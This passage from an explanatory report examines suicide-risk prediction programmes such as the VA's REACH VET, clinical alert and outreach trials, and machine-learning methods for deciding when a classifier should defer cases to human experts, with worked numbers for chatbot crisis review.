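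A coordinator at the facility receives the names and passes each one to a suitable clinician. The clinician reviews the veteran's treatment, considers adding measures such as a safety plan or closer monitoring, and contacts the veteran. Matthew Miller, the VA's head of suicide prevention, told Government Executive that these conversations have no script. The clinician explains that the veteran appears to be at elevated risk, offers help and asks what would be useful. A false alarm therefore takes some staff time and leads to an unsettling call, which is far less harmful than a forced admission.

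Like the earlier percentage cut-offs, this one fixes the workload but not the level of risk. A facility with 50,000 patients will have about 50 names on its list, however the scores are spread. *High dimensional predictions of suicide risk in 4.2 million US Veterans* describes the model as a way to target limited clinical resources. But two veterans with the same score can get different treatment if one of them attends a facility with more high-risk patients. Coordinators' workloads can also differ, because bigger facilities have longer lists. Some coordinators told Government Executive that large caseloads and small teams made it hard to keep pursuing veterans who didn't respond.

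A cut-off this high also misses nearly all the deaths. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET* reports that 98.1% of suicides occurred among patients the model had not flagged, and that its PPV for suicide was 0.05%, or one death for every 2,000 flags. Ronald Kessler, who helped to build the model, told Government Executive that applying another model to recently hospitalised veterans would reach three times as many people who die by suicide for the same money. One such model, in *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization*, had a PPV of 1.2% over 12 months when it selected the highest-risk 5% of veterans leaving psychiatric wards.

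GAO's *Veteran Suicide* (2022), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the programme identified veterans whom other screening programmes had not. McCarthy, in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, reports that 72% of suicides occurred among patients who had screened negative on a standard questionnaire that asks about suicidal thoughts.

### What happened to the flagged veterans

*Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) examined the records of 173,313 veterans, including 40,816 whom the programme had flagged in 2017 and 2018. The VA had not chosen the flagged veterans at random, so the researchers needed another way to estimate what would have happened without the programme.

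A recent suicide attempt raises a veteran's score, so the model tends to flag people just after an unusually bad period, and many would improve anyway (*regression to the mean*). Comparing each veteran before and after the flag would therefore not isolate the programme's effect. To account for this, McCarthy and colleagues ran the model on records from 2014 and 2015 to find the veterans it would have flagged then. Both then and during the programme, they also followed patients ranked between the top 0.1% and the top 0.3%, who never got the programme. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of veterans with a recorded suicide attempt from the six months before the flag to the six months after it.

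| Period | Top 0.1% | Next tier | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the programme, 2014–15 | −7 | −3 | −4 |
| During the programme, 2017–18 | −10 | −4 | −6 |

The before-and-after comparison shows a fall of 10 points with the programme, but a fall of 7 points also appeared without it. Subtracting one difference from the other leaves a reduction of 2 points. After adjusting for age and sex, McCarthy and colleagues put the reduction at 5 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 3 to 6. It is odd that this adjustment more than doubled the estimate, since the groups were very similar in age and sex, and the smaller figure seems safer to rely on. However, clinicians who watch a patient more closely may record attempts they would otherwise have missed, which would hide part of any real improvement.

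Flagged veterans also completed slightly more outpatient appointments and had fewer psychiatric admissions. Among those without a recent safety plan, the programme raised the chance of getting one by about 8 percentage points. In December 2018, clinicians tried to contact 86% of the flagged veterans and reached 71% of those, or about 61% of the whole list. In March 2017 they had reached only 32%. The analysis counted every flagged veteran, whether or not clinicians reached them, so the effect on those who spoke to a clinician could be larger.

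Suicide deaths did not fall among flagged veterans, of whom 84 of 30,288 (0.28%) died by suicide within six months, compared with 0.25% of the equivalent group before the programme. In the next tier, the rate went from 0.18% to 0.16%. The adjusted estimate was an increase of 0.07 percentage points, with an interval from a decrease of 0.06 to an increase of 0.19, which is compatible with no effect and also with a reduction of about a fifth. McCarthy and colleagues calculated that detecting a 10% reduction would require at least 430,000 observations, almost three times as many as they had.

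Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, extended the comparison to 266,246 observations and up to two years, and again found no clear difference in suicide. A hazard ratio compares the rate of an event between groups, with 1 meaning no difference. For suicide the ratio was 1.18 at six months, 1.25 at one year and 0.92 at two years, and all three intervals included 1. Detecting a 10% difference over one year would require about 1.4 million patients. The programme flagged about 22,000 new veterans a year in its early period, so reaching that number would take decades.

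Dent and colleagues suggest that the programme may prevent attempts but not deaths because people who die by suicide tend to be older, are more often male and use more lethal methods than those who survive an attempt. The fall in attempts may also have another cause, since trends in the two tiers differed slightly before the flag, even after the adjustments. Only a randomised trial could rule out another cause.

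### Sex, race and the revised model

*Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 investigation by the news organisation The Fuller Project, reported that the model gave extra weight to being "divorced and male" or "widowed and male" and to being a white man, but to no group of women. The model left out military sexual trauma and violence by a partner, both of which are linked to suicide among female veterans. About one in three women and one in 50 men tell their VA clinician that they experienced sexual trauma in the military. Miller replied that the VA had considered military sexual trauma but that it was not among the most powerful predictors.

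Both positions can be correct. Men die by suicide at a higher rate, so a model built to find as many deaths as possible will flag men more often. When more than nine in ten patients in the high-risk tiers are men, a factor that predicts suicide mainly among women adds little to overall accuracy, even if it would greatly improve predictions for women. A fairer test would be whether the model finds the same share of deaths among women as among men. The VA declined to give The Fuller Project data on the veterans it had flagged, so outsiders couldn't check this.

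The VA introduced a revised model, REACH VET 2.0, in June 2025. It includes sexual trauma and partner violence and drops race and ethnicity, according to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025). The article also cites anonymous surveys suggesting that more than two in three women veterans may have experienced such trauma, about twice as many as tell a clinician, so the new variable will miss many of them. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's summary, *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients*, describes a model that uses 650 predictors, identifies cases better and performs equitably across demographic groups. Both evaluations of attempts and deaths concern the old model.

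### Getting a doctor to act on an alert

REACH VET has coordinators who follow up each name. In most clinics, a doctor would have to deal with a flag while already seeing a patient about something else. In *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of delivering the flag at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, in neurology clinics that did not routinely ask patients about suicide.

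When a patient checked in, a model estimated the risk of a suicide attempt in the next 30 days. If the estimate was at least 2%, the computer randomly selected one of two notices to show the clinician. One was a pop-up window that interrupted the clinician's work. The other was a line in the patient's summary panel that read "elevated suicide risk score", which was easy to overlook. Over six months the model flagged 596 of 7,732 visits, or 8%.

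| | Pop-up | Passive notice |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged visits | 289 | 307 |
| Clinician chose to assess suicide risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Assessment recorded in the notes | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

A year earlier, clinicians in the same clinics had recorded an assessment at 8% of visits by patients with similar scores, so the passive notice did no better than no notice. The pop-up worked much better, but at 58% of visits where it appeared, the clinician did not choose to assess the patient, and about half of the clinicians who said they would assess the patient did not record an assessment.

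The trial was too small to show whether the alerts prevented suicide attempts, but it does give some evidence about the model's accuracy. The average predicted risk was a little over 3%, so about 19 of the 561 patients would be expected to attempt suicide within 30 days. Walsh and colleagues found no recorded attempts or suicidal thoughts in either group. The medical centre's records would miss an attempt treated elsewhere, but they probably would not have missed all 19. The assessments can't explain the absence of attempts in the passive group, because clinicians assessed almost no one in it. The model probably overestimated the risk in these clinics several times over, so the 2% threshold corresponded to a much lower real risk.

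Too many interruptions lead to *alert fatigue*, the same problem as the alarm fatigue described earlier. Clinicians therefore prefer passive notices, though they know they may overlook them. Blecker, Pandya and colleagues (2019) note in *Interruptive Versus Noninterruptive Clinical Decision Support* that such notices may cause less fatigue. The Vanderbilt trial could hardly have measured the problem, because its 289 pop-ups went to a pool of 71 clinicians, an average of about four each in six months.

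Alert fatigue can mean that a lower threshold reaches fewer people in danger. In an invented example, a strict setting raises 100 alerts a month, 10 of them true, and doctors act on 80% of alerts, so they reach eight people in danger. A looser setting raises 400 alerts, 16 of them true, but doctors act on only 40%, so they reach about six. A hospital therefore can't work out the effect of a threshold from the model's sensitivity alone. *Estimates of Workload Associated With Suicide Risk Alerts* adds that the workload also depends on how staff handle repeated alerts about the same patient, and on how many alerts concern risks the clinician already knows about. Suppressing those alerts would reduce the workload without raising the threshold for new cases.

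### When the offer of help does harm

An alert that reaches the right doctor is useful only if the help that follows works. Gregory Simon and colleagues, who also developed some of the better prediction models, tested two inexpensive programmes in *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (2022). They selected 18,882 outpatients who had reported frequent thoughts of death or self-harm on a depression questionnaire that four US health systems give routinely. They randomly assigned them to usual care alone or to usual care plus an offer of one of the two programmes.

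Both offers arrived as online messages through the patient's medical record. In care management, staff regularly asked about suicide risk and encouraged patients to get suitable follow-up care. The skills programme used videos to teach four techniques from dialectical behaviour therapy, such as mindfulness and paced breathing, and a coach sent messages of encouragement. According to the trial's protocol, *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt*, the researchers assigned patients before contacting them and did not contact the usual-care group. The trial therefore measured the effect of making the offer, whether or not the patient accepted. Only 31% took up care management and 39% the skills programme.

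Psychiatric News' *Two Low-Intensity Outreach Programs Fail to Reduce Self-Harm Risk, Study Finds* (2022) gives the share of each group who harmed themselves, fatally or not, within 18 months. The hazard ratios, from the trial report, compare each programme with usual care.

| Group | Self-harm | Hazard ratio (97.5% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 3.10% | – |
| Offered care management | 3.27% | 1.07 (0.84 to 1.37) |
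| Offered skills training | 3.92% | 1.29 (1.02 to 1.64) |

Care management made no detectable difference. Offering skills training increased self-harm, by about one extra person for every 120 offered it. The confidence interval only just excludes 1 (no effect), and the interval for severe self-harm includes it, so the true harm may be smaller than estimated. But a benefit looks very unlikely.

Nobody knows why the offer did harm. NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory's *SPOT Finds No Reduction in Suicide Risk for At-Risk Adults* (2022) reports that patients who started a programme and left within three months had the highest risk, while those who refused outright had the lowest. Giving up on a programme might discourage people, but patients in worse distress may also be more likely to start one and drop out. Simon pointed to the lack of immediate feedback, since staff can't tell how a patient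 is receiving their messages. In an editorial quoted by Psychiatric News, Barbara Stanley and Lisa Dixon suggested that the problem may have been the way the therapies were delivered rather than the therapies themselves.

The distinction matters less for setting a threshold than for research, because B, the good done in a true case, depends on how staff deliver the response. A trial like this estimates the expected good minus the expected harm, p × B − (1 − p) × C, averaged over the whole group, without anyone needing to know which patients were the true cases. The result for skills training was negative. If B is negative, no threshold justifies the response, and a more accurate flag makes things worse by directing the offer to the people it harms. Simon and colleagues concluded only that these two programmes, as tested, were not worth offering, not that health systems should stop looking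 for patients at risk.

The cheapest responses available to a chatbot company, such as an automatic message or a link to breathing exercises, look more like these offers than like a call from a clinician who knows the patient, so the company can't assume they are harmless.

### How accurate a flag must be to pay for the response

If a response works, its price and effect determine how accurate the flag has to be. In the cost model described earlier, Ross and colleagues required a PPV for suicide attempts of 0.8% for follow-up calls and 1.7% for cognitive behavioural therapy. Therapy prevents far more attempts than calls do, but its higher price means it needs the more accurate flag.

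This is because a health system pays for everyone it flags, but only the true cases can benefit. Ross and colleagues added $76 for an appointment to assess each flagged patient. Allowing for patients who decline, the calls then cost about $170 per flagged patient and therapy about $1,050. Therapy costs six times as much and prevents a little less than three times as many attempts, so each dollar spent on therapy prevents about half as many. To match the calls' value, therapy needs about twice the share of true cases among flagged patients.

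When Ross and colleagues halved or doubled the suicide risk in the population, the required PPV barely changed, because the cost per flagged patient and the gain per true case stayed the same. But the accuracy a model needed to reach that PPV did change. With half the risk and specificity held at 95%, the required sensitivity doubled.

They also evaluated a test with 25% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Using it to target calls would cost $107,000 for each additional year of life in full health, within their limit of $150,000. Using it to target therapy would prevent three times as many deaths but cost $221,000 for each additional year, above the limit.

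Net benefit, the measure that Vickers and colleagues use to score a test, gives the same verdict. Dividing it by the number of people tested, n, makes it comparable between populations of different sizes:

net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × p* / (1 − p*)

The factor p* / (1 − p*) is the threshold expressed as odds, and it equals C / B. Among 100,000 primary care patients, 175 will attempt suicide within a year. The test flags about 44 of them, along with 4,991 patients who will not. For calls, p* is 0.8%, so each false alarm counts as 0.008 / 0.992, or about 0.0081, of a true case. The false alarms therefore offset about 40 true cases, leaving a net benefit of 4 per 100,000, or 0.00004 per person. For therapy, p* is 1.7%, so the same false alarms offset 86 true cases and the net benefit is −42 per 100,000. Calling no one would score 0 and calling all 100,000 patients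 about −630, so the test is barely worth using for calls.

All of these figures depend on B, and Ross and colleagues assumed that calls reduce attempts by 17% and that 99.4% of patients accept them. They took the acceptance rate from a trial among military personnel with suicidal thoughts or a past attempt. In Simon's trial, fewer than a third of patients took up care management, and the largest reduction in self-harm within the interval for its effect was 16%. That trial makes the assumptions look optimistic for people who never asked for help, though it doesn't refute them, because it used portal messages rather than telephone calls. When Ross and colleagues lowered the acceptance rate to 50%, the required PPV for calls rose to 1.2%.

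The same figures suggest that the VA's cut-off reflects its staffing more than its patients' risk. Ross and colleagues put the PPV needed to justify calls at only 0.07% a year for suicide deaths. More than twice that share of the veterans just below the REACH VET cut-off died by suicide within six months. If outreach works as well as the cost model assumes, the VA should extend it to them. The VA could test this by offering outreach to a random half of that tier and comparing suicide attempts, which are common enough to measure.

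## Systems that learn when to pass a case to an expert, from character readers to mammograms

The VA's model identifies the veterans with the highest scores, but it doesn't estimate whether a clinician would judge a particular veteran's risk better than the model did. Computer scientists have worked on that kind of question since the 1950s, at first for machines that read printed characters. In their methods, passing a case to a person is one of the machine's possible outputs and has its own penalty.

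### Chow's rule

A machine that can't tell a smudged O from a Q can guess, or it can reject the character and leave it to a clerk. In 1957 C. K. Chow worked out when it should reject. Suppose a correct reading costs nothing, an error costs 1, and a rejection costs d, which is some fraction of an error. If the most probable letter has probability p, a guess has an expected cost of 1 − p. Rejecting is cheaper when 1 − p is greater than d, so the machine should reject when

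p < 1 − d

If an error costs five times as much as the clerk's time, d is 0.2, and the machine reads a character only when it estimates at least an 80% chance of being right.

A lower d means more rejections and fewer errors. Chow (1970) showed in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rates at different values of d. Suppose raising d from 0.10 to 0.11 makes the machine read another 1% of all characters. The machine gives each of these readings an 89% to 90% probability of being correct, so about 10.5% of them will be wrong, and the overall error rate rises by about 0.1 percentage points. Adding up such steps gives the error rate at any d without anyone checking the readings, provided the machine's probabilities are correct.

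Rejection has diminishing returns, as *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) also finds. When the machine is choosing between two letters, it has close to a 50% chance of being right about the first characters it rejects, so two rejections prevent about one error. Once it is rejecting characters it has a 95% chance of reading correctly, preventing one error takes 20 rejections.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) gives the rule for two classes. If the classes are "dangerous" and "harmless" and d is 0.2, the system answers "dangerous" when the probability of danger is above 80%, answers "harmless" when it is below 20%, and rejects everything in between. Pauker and Kassirer's two thresholds for doctors work the same way. Under the two-class rule, though, a conversation with a 5% chance of being dangerous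 would pass as harmless without a human seeing it, because the rule treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad.

Unequal losses change the result. Suppose p is now the probability of danger, a missed case causes a loss of M, and a review causes a loss of d. Leaving a conversation alone then has an expected loss of p × M. If the reviewer is always right, the system should ask for a review when p is above d / M. When M is 1,000 times d, that threshold is 0.1%.

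Both versions need accurate probabilities, which deep neural networks often fail to provide. Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that the system only has to determine which side of the threshold a case falls on, not the exact probability, and they train classifiers to do that directly.

### Comparing the machine with the expert

Chow's d is the same for every character, as though the clerk were equally good at all of them. Learning to defer, which David Madras and colleagues introduced in 2018, replaces this constant with the errors of a real expert. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, describe a system with two parts. A classifier h predicts the answer, and a *rejector* r decides who answers, with r(x) = 1 if the case goes to the expert and 0 if the classifier keeps it. The system loss is

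L(h, r) = E[ (1 − r(x)) × ℓ(h(x), y) + r(x) × ℓₑ(m, y) ]

Here x is the information the system has about the case, y is the correct answer and m is the expert's answer. The classifier's loss is ℓ, the expert's loss is ℓₑ, and E means the average over all cases. If ℓₑ is constant, the problem reduces to Chow's. If every error has a loss of 1, whoever makes it, the best policy is to defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier's best guess.

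This policy can reverse Chow's decisions. Two invented conversations illustrate this. In conversation A, the user writes in slang that the reviewer knows well but that is rare in the classifier's training data. Conversation B is one ambiguous line from a new account, and the reviewer has no more information than the classifier does.

| | Classifier right | Reviewer right | Chow's rule, d = 0.2 | Learning to defer |
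|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation A | 90% | 97% | Classifier decides | Reviewer decides |
| Conversation B | 60% | 55% | Reviewer decides | Classifier decides |

The reviewer is more accurate than the classifier on A, even though the classifier is confident. The classifier is unsure about B, but a review would take time and lead to slightly more errors. The case against reviewing B assumes that the reviewer only labels the chat. A reviewer who can ask the user a question may do much better than 55%, and a training set of labels doesn't capture that.

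The system loss is hard to minimise directly because the number of errors changes in jumps, while the usual training methods adjust a network in tiny steps and need a loss that changes smoothly. Mozannar and Sontag therefore use a smooth substitute, called a *surrogate loss*. They add "defer" to the list of possible answers, so a network that sorts conversations into dangerous and harmless has three outputs, with probabilities that add up to 1. For each training example, the loss falls as the network puts more probability on the true label. If the expert got that example right, the loss also falls as the network puts more probability on "defer", so the network learns to defer on the kinds of cases the expert tends to get right.

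Suppose 80% of conversations of some kind are harmless and the expert is right about 90% of all conversations of that kind. Training pushes the three outputs towards 42% for harmless (0.8 / 1.9), 11% for dangerous (0.2 / 1.9) and 47% for defer (0.9 / 1.9). "Defer" has the highest probability, so the case goes to the expert. Mozannar and Sontag prove that minimising the surrogate loss produces the best possible policy if the network is flexible enough and has enough data.

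Training both parts together also helps when the classifier is too simple to handle every case. In one of Mozannar and Sontag's examples, the population consists of two groups and the classifier can only draw a straight line. A line fitted to everyone separates the classes badly in both groups. But the expert classifies the larger group perfectly, so a jointly trained system can send that group to the expert and fit the line to the smaller one.

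Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, object that such a classifier is useless on the cases it was trained to hand to reviewers, so the system has no sensible answer for those cases if reviewers are suddenly unavailable. They would rather train the classifier first and then fit a deferral rule around it. Joint training is also difficult in principle. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, prove that even when some pair of straight-line rules would make no errors, no efficient method can be relied on to find a pair much better than guessing, unless a standard assumption of complexity theory is false.

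### CoDoC and breast screening

CoDoC, a system from Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind, works this way. It leaves an existing diagnostic AI unchanged, which matters in medicine because regulators or the manufacturer may not allow changes. For a new patient, it uses only the diagnostic AI's confidence score, not the mammogram. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, trained it on past patients' scores, what the clinicians decided, and whether each patient turned out to have cancer.

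CoDoC uses these records to estimate, for each possible score, whether the clinicians' verdict would be more accurate than the AI's. Accuracy here is a mix of sensitivity and specificity, and the developers choose the weight of each. CoDoC defers to the clinicians at the scores where their estimated accuracy is higher.

The estimates are unreliable when there are few cancers to learn from, because many ranges of scores fit the records equally well. An earlier method searched for cut-offs that worked on past cases. CoDoC instead smooths the data, so a cancer with a score of 0.62 also counts as evidence about scores close to 0.62. On large training sets the two methods performed almost identically, but CoDoC did better on a small one.

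The main test used the records of 25,856 women screened in England, 414 of whom had a cancer confirmed within 39 months. Two human readers normally examine each mammogram there, and a third opinion sometimes settles the result.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Diagnostic AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Two readers with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
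| CoDoC with two readers, favouring sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC with two readers, favouring specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |

With the last setting, CoDoC found about as many cancers as the two readers did. It would have called back 41 women per 1,000 for further tests instead of 48, and cut human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per case. The share of women called back who had cancer would have risen from about 22% to 26%. The figures in the table imply that false alarms fell by about a fifth, although the abstract gives 25%.

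At the setting that favours sensitivity, the system finds about 14 more cancers than the two readers but raises about 250 more false alarms, or 18 for each extra cancer. Dvijotham and colleagues call its specificity at this setting "non-inferior", which in their tests allows a loss of up to five percentage points. That margin is far too wide for a rare condition, since a five-point loss in this group would mean about 1,270 more false alarms, more than doubling the readers' total.

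Dvijotham and colleagues also tried CoDoC on chest X-rays from tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh, with five commercial AI systems. CoDoC reduced false alarms for three of them but did not improve on the two best, which were already much more accurate than the radiologists. To find out whether a different rule could have helped, the researchers let CoDoC train on the test cases and defer in up to ten separate ranges of scores. Even with these advantages, it barely improved on either system. A chatbot company could run the same check before paying for reviewers, if it had reliable labels.

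All these results come from replaying old records, and Google DeepMind (2023) describes the medical settings as hypothetical. The clinicians gave their verdicts while reading every mammogram as usual. In a clinic that used CoDoC, they would see only the deferred cases, a smaller and probably harder set with a different share of cancers, and might decide differently.

### Fraud teams and limited reviewers

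CoDoC limits the readers' work only indirectly, by passing them the cases they are likely to judge better than the AI. A fraud team, by contrast, has a fixed number of analysts. In Leitão and colleagues' example, a model screens thousands of online purchases a day and the analysts see only a small fraction, perhaps the 5% that are hardest to judge.

Mozannar and colleagues add such a limit to the system loss as a constraint that the system may defer at most a share β of cases. With a limit of 5%, the system should rank cases by how much a human would improve on the machine and defer the top 5%. That list can be very different from the 5% of cases the machine is least sure about, because the list leaves out cases like conversation B.

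The limit also affects which reviewer should get which case. Suppose one analyst is correct on 95% of cases, whether easy or hard, and another is correct on 90% of easy cases but only 60% of hard ones. Ordinary learning to defer assigns each case separately, so it would send everything to the first analyst. But if there is one easy case and one hard case, and each analyst has time for only one, the first should take the hard case. The expected number of errors is then 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15, compared with 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.45 if they swap.

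*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) addresses this problem with a method called DeCCaF, which trains one model to recognise fraud and another to predict the experts' decisions. Its loss function weights each case separately, so a missed fraud can count for more than a wrongly refused customer. The experiments use a public set of one million synthetic bank account applications, 1.1% of them fraudulent. That rate is close to the 1% in the invented table of conversations, although a chatbot company may face a rate ten times lower.

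Leitão and colleagues identify two problems with the data used for learning to defer. The method requires the expert's decision on every training case, but analysts review only the cases that the existing system sends them. Those cases are also not a random sample, so a model of the analysts' judgement may fail on the others. A chatbot company whose reviewers read only flagged chats would have the same problems, because it has no record of how they would judge an unflagged one.

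The other problem is *selective labels*, meaning that a decision can prevent anyone from finding out whether it was correct. If an analyst declines a purchase, nobody learns whether it was fraudulent. If a reviewer alerts a user's family and the user survives, the company can't tell whether the alert prevented a death or was unnecessary. Fraudsters also change their methods once a system starts to catch them, so the old training data become less useful.

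### People miss what they rarely see

Deferring makes sense only if the human is better than the system at that case, but researchers often measure human accuracy under conditions unlike those of the real job. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people searching through images miss a much larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*.

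Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether breast radiologists at a US hospital miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to 1%. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in one sitting, knowing they were in a study.

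| | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Normal work, about 1% cancers | 30% | 20% |
| Study session, 50% cancers | 12% | 27% |

The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers in their normal work, and all six readers in the later session found seven of those 15. The settings differed in more than the share of cancers, so other differences could have contributed. But Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists would, if anything, have tried harder with patients they believed to be real.

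Caution may explain part of the effect, since people are less willing to call a doubtful case positive when positives are rare. The difference in false alarms fits that explanation, but it could be due to chance. If caution is the cause, a company could offset it by telling reviewers to forward more doubtful cases. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute the effect to wandering attention instead. If they are right, shorter shifts might help more.

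The effect can be very large for the rarest targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Reading a chat differs from searching an image, and these studies don't show that the effect is as large for chats. If reviewers behave similarly with chats, a company that tests them on a set where half the chats are dangerous will overestimate how many dangerous chats they find at work. A good flag would reduce the problem because reviewers who read only flagged chats would see true cases fairly often. In the invented example, 1% of all conversations are dangerous, compared with 15% of flagged ones. A very low threshold for flagging takes away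 some of that advantage.

Most laboratory attempts to reduce the effect have failed, including making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of an image they had not yet looked at. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. They asked students to find a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of the images. When they mixed in 50 extra images that contained a T and told the students afterwards where it was, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary images, with no clear rise in false alarms. Airport security similarly projects fake weapons onto X-rays of real bags.

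A chatbot company could insert known crisis conversations into its reviewers' queue. Evans and colleagues suggest the same technique for auditing radiologists, because it measures how many true cases each reader misses. But in Becker and colleagues' later experiments, the extra targets mostly helped people find similar ones. Practising on explicit suicide threats might not help reviewers much in noticing a message like the one about the record collection.

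A human reader may dismiss an AI's flag even when it is correct. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, human second readers missed cancer in 45 of 1,760 readings. In 13 of those 45, the AI had correctly marked the cancer and the human dismissed the mark.

### Experts whose accuracy drifts

Human accuracy also changes during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity was 83% in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. That drop would raise false alarms from 17% to 28% of healthy patients.

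Mou and colleagues therefore let the expert's chance of being right vary with time as well as with the case. Their system defers when the expert is at least as likely as the classifier to be right at that moment. One version uses a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one case to the next. Its inputs are the current case and whether the expert was right about the last deferred case whose outcome is known.

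They compared it with ordinary learning to defer on three tasks. In sorting pictures, with an expert whose accuracy followed a real annotator's sharp decline, the system's accuracy rose from 90.4% to 93.7%. In recognising hate speech, with an expert who got steadily worse, it rose from 90.7% to 92.1%. For chest X-rays, the chance of ranking a patient with a given finding above one without it rose from 0.79 to 0.84.

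Nearly all the experts in these tests were simulated, and Mou and colleagues exaggerated the drift for the X-rays to make the methods easier to compare. Replaying the real answers of three people who had labelled pictures gave similar gains, although for one of them the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

Removing all feedback about the expert's correctness lowered performance by at most 0.4 percentage points in the picture task, because the network had already learned the usual pattern of decline. That is encouraging for crisis review, where a company seldom learns whether a reviewer was right but does know how long they have been working. Feedback was more useful when the expert departed from that pattern, and a company that gets no feedback would miss such changes.

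When the system estimates that the expert is tired, it handles more cases itself. Mou and colleagues warn that this can reduce human oversight just when the model is making mistakes. With suicidal users, a tired reviewer may still be better than none, and bringing in a rested reviewer is safer than deferring less. A system that rarely defers also has little chance to detect when the expert has recovered, so Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally to check.

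### Why rare danger strains these methods

A system trained to make as few errors as possible may never defer at all. In the invented test from the first part of this report, with a base rate of 0.1%, a flagged conversation has a 1.8% chance of being dangerous, so a classifier that calls it harmless is right 98.2% of the time. A reviewer with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% would be right about 95% of the time, so the rule that minimises errors does not pass the conversation to the reviewer. It would defer only if the chance of danger were above about 5.3%, which no conversation reaches on this test.

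Now suppose a missed case counts 99 times as much as a false alarm, and reading a chat counts a tenth as much as a false alarm. Leaving the flagged conversation alone has an expected loss of 0.018 × 99, or 1.78. Sending it to the reviewer has an expected loss of about 0.33: 0.18 for the dangers the reviewer would miss, 0.05 for false alarms and 0.10 for the reading. Deferring is now much better, and it stays better until the probability of danger falls below about 0.17%. The system loss can include these weights if the company specifies them.

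Estimates are unstable when there are few positive cases, even if each type of error is weighted correctly. In the English breast-screening data, the part of the training set used to fit CoDoC had 12,169 cases, including 243 cancers. If 0.1% of conversations were dangerous, the same number of conversations would include about 12 dangerous ones. In one of the American tests, CoDoC had only 26 cancers to learn from. It matched the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7% with about half as many readings, but the test set contained about 30 cancers, so one more miss would have lowered the sensitivity by about three percentage points.

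Conversations also lack a test like a biopsy that can establish the right answer. If a company treats its reviewers' verdicts as the truth, the reviewers are right by definition, and the system minimises errors by deferring every time. Mozannar and colleagues insist on keeping the true label separate from the human's prediction. For X-rays, the label might be the consensus of at least three radiologists, excluding the one who receives deferred cases. A company could set up a similar panel of clinicians, but clinicians often disagree about such conversations, and the system would then count a reviewer who sides with the minority as wrong.

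### A bound on missed cases

*Conformal risk control*, a method that Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2022, partly solves the problem of scarce data. It uses a sample of cases with known answers to set a threshold that keeps the expected share of misses below a chosen limit, even if the model's probabilities are wrong.

Suppose a company has n conversations that experts have confirmed as dangerous and that played no part in training the model. At a given threshold, the model misses k of them. To keep the expected miss rate at or below α, the company uses the highest threshold at which

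(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 counts the next dangerous conversation, whose score is unknown, as a miss. For a limit of 5%, 1 / (n + 1) must be at most 0.05 even if the threshold misses none of the known cases, so n must be at least 19. With exactly 19, the threshold must be low enough to flag all of them. If the next dangerous conversation comes from the same population, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 20, so the chance that it scores lowest and goes unflagged is at most 1 in 20.

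To find 19 dangerous conversations at a base rate of 0.1%, experts would have to read about 19,000 randomly sampled ones, and nearly half of all samples that size would contain fewer than 19. The company can't take the 19 from its flagged conversations, because these leave out the low-scoring cases that the model misses. It could sample high-scoring conversations more heavily and correct for that in the calculation, which would save some reading. Either way, experts would read many private conversations that involve no danger.

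More cases allow a less extreme threshold. With 99 confirmed cases, the threshold may miss four, since 5 / 100 is 5%. But finding 99 cases takes about 99,000 conversations. Meeting a 1% limit also requires 99 cases, and the threshold must then catch every one.

The 5% is an average over all the samples the company might have drawn. With 19 cases, there is about a 13% chance that the chosen threshold misses more than 10% of future dangerous conversations. The limit applies only to the population as a whole, so the system could miss a far larger share of cases among teenagers or people writing in a less common language. It no longer holds once users write differently or the company replaces the model. It also doesn't limit false alarms. If one of the 19 people wrote in an everyday tone, a threshold low enough to flag that conversation might flag half of all the others.

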